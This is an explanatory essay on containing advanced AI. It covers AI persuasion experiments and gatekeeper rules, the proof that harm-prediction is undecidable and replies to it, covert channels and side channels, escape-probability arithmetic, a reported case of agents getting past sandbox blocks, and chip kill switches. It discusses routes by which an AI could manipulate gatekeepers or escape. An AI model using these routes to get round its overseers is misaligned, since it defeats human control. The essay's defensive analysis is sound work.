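Researchers have since measured AI persuasion far more carefully. In a typical experiment, participants rate their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discuss it with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate it again.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments with about 77,000 participants, 19 models and 707 issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27 per cent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the models' claims less accurate.

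Some of the same researchers then compared AI with skilled humans in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who helped to choose the issues, had three weeks' notice and each did about eight hours of paid research. The debaters moved participants' views 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal and talked to an AI, 48 per cent ended up supporting it.

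The models seem to have won by supplying more information. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply with almost no delay and made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited a model to roughly the debaters' reply length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

Participants were bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. A gatekeeper who can't spot a false argument for opening the box may also miss a false argument that a design is safe.

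When participants rated the same proposals again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a gatekeeper who lets an AI out can't undo that after changing their mind, so persuasion that lasts ten minutes may be enough.

Changing someone's opinion is also different from getting them to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated across models and strategies, so an AI that is good at changing political opinions isn't necessarily good at getting a gatekeeper to plug in a cable.

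*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested a choice closer to the chemists' daily work. Participants chose one of five books, and 61 per cent picked a sponsored one when a chatbot tried to steer them towards it, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance. Chemists could let a model talk them into one of five molecules in a similar way without breaking any rule.

### From ordinary users to forewarned gatekeepers

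The people in these studies were not trained as gatekeepers and had no duty to refuse anything. Many also held opinions that a good argument ought to change. A gatekeeper would know that the AI might be trying to manipulate them, and several experiments suggest that knowing this helps people resist.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) studied 3,208 Americans who talked with a chatbot that argued one side of a political issue. Some of them first read a short warning that chatbots can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced the change in their views by about 48 per cent. Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear further difference.

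Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a similar effect among 1,500 British adults. Their chatbot moved views by 12.6 points when it had no label and by 13.1 points when a label identified it as AI. When participants also read its instructions, including one to hide its aim, the effect fell to 6.3 points. Nearly everyone had realised they were talking to an AI anyway, so the label gave them little new information.

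Training may also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) reports that a role-playing exercise about how developers train language models made people less likely overall to give in to a chatbot in scenarios involving a donation, a payment and a hotel. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) cites an older meta-analysis on inoculation, which found that practising against weakened versions of an argument also helped people resist arguments the practice hadn't covered.

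Gatekeepers would work with the AI for months, which might give it time to influence them gradually. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their views on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. These participants' views moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary), while one openly persuasive conversation moved another group's by 0.36.

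The slow approach failed partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten participants in the stealth group never saw the chatbot mention a basic income. Participants also rated the chatbot as more biased than the unmodified version. A sealed AI would have more chances to persuade people, because its own work and the limits on it would come up all the time. It might also plan ahead, whereas these chatbots followed one fixed and deliberately restrained instruction.

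These findings suggest that a trained, forewarned gatekeeper would be harder to persuade than an ordinary user, but they don't show how much harder. Even if the average effect were halved, the AI would need only one lapse. None of these studies had a model spend weeks trying to persuade trained staff who would lose their jobs if they broke a rule. Until a study does, laboratories have no good basis for putting a number on the risk. A future system might also be much more persuasive than the models tested so far.

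Developers could at least measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and how well those tactics work, before relying on gatekeepers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the two separately in experiments on public policy, finance and health.

### Rules for gatekeepers

Defenders of containment propose training, screening and rotating staff rather than leaving one person alone with the AI. They would also restrict the AI's answers to narrow formats and give the people who talk to it no power to release it.

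| Rule | Effect on persuasion | Effect on work that nobody can check |
|---|---|---|
| Train and warn staff | Probably makes persuasion harder | Makes staff more careful, but a hidden flaw stays hidden |
| Rotate staff | Gives the AI less time with each person, but more people to try | A newcomer may notice what others missed |
| Require two people to agree | Helps if the AI can't persuade both with the same argument | Gives each result another reviewer |
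| Give staff no power to release the AI | Prevents a persuaded member of staff from simply opening the box | None, because using the work doesn't require releasing the AI |
| Allow only narrow answers | Leaves little or no room for argument | Helps only if staff can verify the answer |

Rotating gatekeepers can backfire if each of them can release the AI alone. If the AI has a 5 per cent chance of persuading each of 20 gatekeepers, it has about a 64 per cent chance of persuading at least one. If the same people work in ten fixed pairs and both members must agree, the chance falls to about 2.5 per cent, assuming the two decide independently. But an argument that convinces one chemist may well convince a colleague with the same training, especially if the convinced chemist helps to make the case.

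It is safer to give the power to managers who never talk to the model. A chemist without a key to the equipment room can't connect a cable there, even if they come to believe they should. The model could then reach the managers only through the chemists. It might still succeed, because managers listen to colleagues they trust, and a persuaded chemist might carry something out of the facility without asking anyone.

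Narrow answers are a strong defence against persuasion, because a chemist who sees only "yes" or "no" can't be moved by a story or a threat. Short, slow answers should also help, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI lost its advantage over coached debaters under those limits. But a narrow answer can still be false. If the chemists ask whether a molecule is safe, the AI can say "yes" when it isn't.

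The format also makes the model much less useful. A two-page recipe contains about 32,000 bits, so extracting it could take about 32,000 yes-or-no questions. At one a minute for eight hours a day, the chemists would need 67 working days to get the recipe, and any danger in it would remain.

Narrow answers work best when people supply the options. If chemists design 100 molecules and ask the model which to test first, a bad answer may waste months, but it can't introduce a molecule they don't understand. The model could still steer them towards the worst of the 100, so they would have to test its choice as thoroughly as any other.

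The company could check more of the AI's work, but this takes time and expertise. Another laboratory could repeat the tests without seeing the AI's explanations, so that a persuasive account couldn't influence the result. The company could also ask a different AI to look for flaws, but it would need a reason to trust that AI.

### Companies seldom build the box

All these precautions depend on a developer wanting to keep its AI sealed. Sceptics used to say nobody would be dumb enough to give an AI much freedom of action, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, who write that the idea of AI companies keeping advanced systems in a box now seems "rather quaint". Companies connect their models to the internet, let them run code and give them access to customers' emails and calendars. They earn more from models with that access because the models can do more for customers.

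A popular chatbot also has far too many conversations for gatekeepers to read. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, according to Hackenburg and colleagues. If 100 million of them had one conversation each that week, and a gatekeeper could check one every five minutes, a company would need more than 200,000 gatekeepers working 40 hours a week. Users instead decide whether to act on an answer. Many are in Alice's position whenever they run code they can't read, though usually with much less at stake.

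Yudkowsky and Soares add that restraint by one company wouldn't help, because a more reckless competitor would overtake it. That argument is weaker against temporary containment. A company that seals a new model for a month of tests gives its rivals a month, which is a real disadvantage but a much smaller one than never selling the model.

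## How much assurance isolation can give

Isolating a new model for a month of tests is worth the delay only if the isolation is likely to hold. One popular claim is that this has been proven mathematically impossible. The Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*, a press release about work by two of its researchers and others, said that controlling a superintelligent AI would be "fundamentally impossible".

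*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), the study behind the press release, validly proves that nobody can write a program that perfectly predicts harm. It does not prove that containing an AI is impossible.

### Why no program can recognise every harmful program

The proof builds on a 1936 result by Turing. Some programs finish, or halt, and others run forever. Turing asked whether a single procedure could determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt.

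Suppose someone wrote a procedure to predict whether any given program halts or runs forever. A programmer could then write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction, looping forever if the prediction is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". The procedure is wrong about this program either way, so no procedure can be right about every program.

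Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to harm:

1. Suppose a procedure called Harm could take any program and input and always decide correctly whether running the program would harm people.
2. Choose any program T, and suppose that somebody wants to know whether it halts. T only calculates, so it can't hurt anyone.
3. Write a new program that runs T first and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
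4. The new program harms people if T halts, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. Apply Harm to the new program. Its answer also settles whether T halts.
6. Harm could therefore solve Turing's problem for every program. Turing proved that nothing can do this, so Harm cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy blocks its actions whenever there is reason to predict harm and allows them otherwise. A perfect strategy would need Harm, a procedure that decides whether a given program will harm humans. To apply their result to a superintelligence, they assume it could run any program.

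*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about whether an AI's behaviour is safe. It also uses Kurt Gödel's work in logic to argue that in any consistent formal system rich enough to reason about such an AI, some true statements about the AI's safety cannot be proved.

### What the theorem leaves open

People can isolate a computer without predicting whether its program will cause harm. A computer with no network cable can't send data over one, whatever program it is running, and an inspector can check for cables without knowing anything about the program. Alfonseca and colleagues mention sealing an AI in a Faraday cage, and their objection is that people would lose the AI's benefits.

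The theorem also concerns a procedure that judges every output correctly, while a cautious rule can refuse some harmless outputs to avoid approving harmful ones. Refusing every output would block all the harmful ones, but a more useful rule approves only outputs that somebody can show to be safe.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter in which a second program judges each of an AI's outputs and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The filter works for any AI that is certain to halt. An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each output, so it always halts. An agent that works in a loop might not, but its operators can end the run after a set number of steps.

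Writing the judge is the hard part. Melo and colleagues assume somebody has defined which outputs are acceptable, but nobody knows how to do this for something like a new drug.

People can also analyse particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, compares the theorem with a similar result about proofs. No procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. CSER argues that developers could likewise design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs and is easier to analyse.

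Alfonseca and colleagues had already argued that such analysis works only for very restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would have to be far more general. This is an engineering judgement and not part of their proof, but current practice gives it some support. Agents with a command line already write and run their own programs, and developers would have to restrict this to follow CSER's advice. CSER also accepts that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice.

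The study acknowledges that approximate methods could work with a small error rate, and that people use smartphones every day without proof that the phones are safe. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) notes that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs", but still says boxing is unlikely to succeed, based on the judgement of earlier researchers, including Chalmers, who remarked that a leakproof system would be impossible or pointless. The remaining disagreement is about how often a real box would fail.

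### Limits that no intelligence can remove

Ideally, nothing an AI could do would have a real chance of leading to a takeover. *Option control*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the AI's motives would then no longer matter for that risk. Many writers assume that people can't restrict a superintelligence this tightly. Vermeer, who doubted that anyone could reliably stop an AI that had spread around the world, is more hopeful about safeguards set up beforehand.

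In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater hypothesize that practical, reliable safeguards are feasible, because even a superintelligence is bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Their full RAND paper suggests that many existing safeguards that prevent people from accessing information might also work against an AI of any intelligence.

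They illustrate this with two people who exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to read it. As AIvan becomes more capable, the two people take their keys offline, add Faraday shielding and switch to encryption that should resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, which is a random string of 0s and 1s as long as the message.

Both people have a copy of the pad. The sender changes a bit of the message (0 to 1, or 1 to 0) wherever the pad has a 1, and the receiver reverses the changes. If AIvan intercepts a 0, the original bit may have been a 0 that the sender left alone or a 1 that the sender changed. The pad makes both equally likely, so AIvan can learn nothing about the message from the intercepted text except its length, however intelligent AIvan is. This works only if the pad is truly random, the two people use it only once, and neither shows it to AIvan.

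Most encryption relies on a weaker limit. At a trillion guesses a second, trying every 128-bit key would take about 10 billion billion years. But an attacker would look for a shortcut, and mathematicians haven't proved that none exists. *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that results about hard problems mostly concern methods that solve every case, while a particular case may have a pattern that makes it easy. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* raises related objections to the idea that such results will keep AI weak. A result about every case may not settle a particular one, which limits this argument for containment as well as the theorem against it.

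Physics sets a firmer limit on covert channels. The largest number of bits per second that a channel can carry reliably is

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the range of frequencies available, in hertz, and S/N is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. With 10 hertz available and a signal as strong as the noise, C is 10 bits per second. If the operators weaken the signal a thousandfold, C falls to about 0.014 bits per second, and a 16-character password takes about two and a half hours to send instead of 13 seconds. The sender cannot raise C while B and S/N stay the same.

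Isolation protects only against the channels that defenders have dealt with. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that there are finitely many independent physical channels and that defenders can cover them all. The author calls this "a strong claim" and invites readers to attack the list. A complete list of physical effects seems possible, but defenders would still have to find every place where each effect occurs. Layzell's program, for example, used radio waves, which would be on anyone's list, but its aerial was made of circuit-board tracks.

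An AI also couldn't predict everything. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in chaotic systems, tiny uncertainties can grow until they change large events, and that no intelligence can remove them all. Vermeer and Heitzenrater similarly point out that an AI can't be sure of persuading a guard, and that each attempt might expose it. This is less reassuring if the AI can make many attempts that look innocent.

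They also suggest splitting secrets between people. For example, a laboratory could encode its network password as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and give each of five managers a different point on the line. Any two managers can draw the line and read off the password. One manager alone learns nothing useful, because lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height. So an AI would have to persuade two managers to get the password.

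### Safeguards that people have already beaten

Critics of the RAND paper object that people have already defeated several of these safeguards. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, people can carry information out of a shielded room, and attackers bypass encryption by tricking someone who has the password. If people can defeat these safeguards, the critics see no reason to expect them to stop a superintelligence.

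The objection shows that these safeguards can fail, but not how often they would. Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that perfect containment may never exist. They want safeguards that make an attack slower, more expensive and easier to detect. The small number of known attacks on air-gapped networks suggests that isolation does this against human attackers, but that record is much weaker evidence about a more capable opponent.

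AIvan also starts outside the protected computer, while a contained AI is already on it. Encryption can stop a contained AI from reading its operators' passwords or forging their orders, but it doesn't make the AI's answers safe to use.

*Guillotine* (2025) is less optimistic about existing safeguards. It proposes a hypervisor, the layer of software that separates programs sharing a machine, designed specifically for AI systems that could threaten humanity. The design combines familiar techniques with new ones, because a rogue AI might study the hypervisor and the hardware to find a way past them. Removing cables and wireless chips needs no new technology, but this approach would require engineers to design the hypervisor together with the processors, memory, network cards and storage.

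### Three barriers and one insider

Several imperfect barriers together can be much stronger than any one of them. Suppose a laboratory has three barriers, and an escape attempt has a 1-in-20 chance of getting past each. If the failures are independent, the chance of getting past all three is 1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20, or 1 in 8,000.

Now suppose there is also a 1-in-100 chance that an insider helps the AI past every barrier. The total chance of escape becomes 1/100 + (99/100 × 1/8,000), which is slightly over 1 in 100. Almost all the risk comes from the insider, so another barrier would make little difference.

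| Arrangement | Chance of escape |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers | 1 in 8,000 |
| Three barriers and a 1-in-100 insider | 1 in 99 |
| Four barriers and a 1-in-100 insider | 1 in 100 |
| Three barriers and a 1-in-200 insider | 1 in 195 |
| Three barriers that only two insiders together can bypass | 1 in 4,400 |

The last row assumes that each of two people has an independent 1-in-100 chance of helping the AI. Nuclear security relies on similar reasoning. Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, accepts that a larger guard force is more likely to include a traitor, but points out that it also has enough people to require two at every critical task. Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule.

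Shared equipment can also make several safeguards fail at once. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used one package service both to reach the internet and to exchange messages that their sandbox was supposed to block.

Barriers can also fail together because an AI is capable enough to get past all of them. Suppose tests on many AI systems show that a barrier fails 1 time in 20. Every system might have the same 1-in-20 chance of getting past it, or the barrier might always stop 19 systems out of 20 and never stop the twentieth, which is more capable. Both cases would produce the same failure rate. But if the twentieth system can get past all three barriers, the chance of escape is 1 in 20, not the 1 in 8,000 expected if the barriers failed independently.

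Testing each barrier separately can't rule out that the barriers will fail together. About 60 independent attempts with no failures would give 95 per cent confidence that a barrier fails less than 1 time in 20, so testing all three barriers would take about 180 attempts. To show directly, with the same confidence, that the combination fails less than 1 time in 8,000, the laboratory would need about 24,000 attempts with no escape. A claim of 1 in 8,000 therefore usually depends on an untested assumption that the barriers fail independently.

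### Small risks repeated every day

A box that is safe enough for a week may not be safe enough for years. If p is the chance of failure each day, the chance of at least one failure in n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table assumes that p stays the same and that failures on different days are independent.

| Time in the box | Daily chance of 0.1% | Daily chance of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.7% | 0.07% |
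| One month | 3% | 0.3% |
| One year | 31% | 3.6% |
| Two years | 52% | 7% |

If a box has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each day, it is slightly more likely than not to fail within two years. To keep the two-year risk below 1 per cent, the daily chance must be below about 1 in 73,000. Running many boxes has the same effect as running one for longer. If ten laboratories each seal a model for a month at 0.1 per cent a day, the chance that at least one box fails is about 26 per cent.

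The daily chance probably wouldn't stay the same. It might fall as staff fix the faults they find, or rise as they become careless. It could also jump when the laboratory replaces the model with a more capable one, so a good record with the old model would be weak evidence about the new one.

### Chips that stop without permission

If an AI escaped, people would have to find its computers before they could cut the power. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests a way round this in Hall's article. Each data-centre chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute.

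*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes a similar system. A security module on each chip would disable the chip unless it had a current licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. CNAS was mainly concerned with smuggled chips, but Scribner lists the idea among possible AI kill switches.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a more tamper-resistant design. A small circuit on the chip generates a random number. The chip's owner sends this number to an authoriser, who signs it with a secret digital key and sends it back as a licence. The circuit checks the signature and adds to the chip's usage allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance, and when it runs out, the circuit blocks a function the chip needs to work. An old licence can't be reused because it matches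 an old random number.

One of the main difficulties of an off switch is that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a stolen chip hidden offline in a shielded room. A chip that needs permission to keep running would stop there, because no permission could reach it either. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so a server that restarted automatically after a power cut would need new permission before it could run an AI.

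Petrie would put thousands of these circuits on every chip. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about 0.5 per cent of the transistors on a chip with 80 billion. Attackers would have to disable most of the circuits without breaking the chip.

But if all the circuits accept the same secret key, anyone who steals it can unlock them all. Petrie therefore recommends requiring several organisations to use the key together, giving different batches of chips different keys, and mixing several kinds of circuit. Destroying every copy of the key would be just as serious, because the chips could never run again. The authoriser would need backups in several places and would have to protect each one from theft.

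The length of a licence involves another trade-off. With Nitzberg's one-minute signal, the authorities could stop a dangerous AI almost at once, but a short network fault would stop everyone's work. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would give operators time to restore communications, but a dangerous AI could then keep running for days after the authorities refused to renew its licence. They would also have to notice the danger and agree to refuse.

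Petrie's main aim is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips. That would make it hard to train a leading model in secret, but running one takes far fewer chips. Someone who unlocked four chips could run a compressed copy of Mistral Large 4.

### What the chips would need

Manufacturers already have some of the technology. Fist (2024) mentions secure modules on Nvidia's AI chips and a 2023 demonstration in which an Intel processor's security module helped restrict the use of an AI model. But CNAS warns that commercial versions aren't usually designed to resist a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to make them secure enough. Software updates could add a weaker form of licence to some existing chips sooner.

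Governments would also have to check that factories built the circuits correctly. A hidden change during design or manufacture could let the chip ignore its licence. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to detect such tampering and finds that no single technique gives enough protection.

Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. If 1 per cent of a large batch had been altered, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If only 1 in 10,000 had been altered, inspectors would have to take apart about 30,000 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting large-scale tampering than at finding the few chips that one escaped model would need.

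An international agreement looks more feasible here than for most technologies, because only a few countries control the supply chain for the most advanced chips. CNAS names Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan as important partners for the United States. Members would also have to track who owns the chips and inspect some of them for tampering. A country that could make its own advanced chips might stay outside the agreement and leave the circuits out of them.

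*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes a more flexible device, a processor that could provide verifiable evidence of what an AI chip has done and guarantees about what it will do. Countries could use the processor to check one another's compliance with an agreement.

Members would have to decide whose permission a chip needs. If every member has to approve each licence, any one of them can shut down the others' AI industries by refusing. If one approval is enough, no member can stop a system that another wants to keep running. Requiring, say, five approvals out of eight would avoid both extremes, but members would have to agree on the number.

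### Where isolation is worth most

Isolation gives the most assurance during a short test of a system with limited abilities, when the operators need only a few results and have practised their procedures. A laboratory can meet all these conditions when it tests a new model before release, but would struggle to meet them for a product that millions of people use every day.

Isolation works better on weaker systems, which are less likely to find a flaw that their operators missed. The weakest systems hardly need it, though, so isolation is most useful for those that could do serious harm but probably can't defeat several well-built barriers. These systems are hard to identify. RAND's report on emergency preparedness finds no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control. A developer could therefore reasonably start isolating new models before they seem dangerous, while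 mistakes are likely to do less harm.

Operators can be cautious when there are few results to check. If one expert needs two weeks to check a result thoroughly, ten results take 20 weeks, and the laboratory can reject any that remain doubtful. A thousand results would take the same expert about 38 years, so the laboratory would have to hire many more experts or check less carefully.

Regular testing matters because an off switch or an alarm can break without anyone noticing. Suppose a switch has a 1 per cent chance each month of developing a hidden fault. If nobody tests it for five years, it then has a 45 per cent chance of not working when somebody needs it. If staff test it every month and repair any faults, that chance never rises above about 1 per cent.
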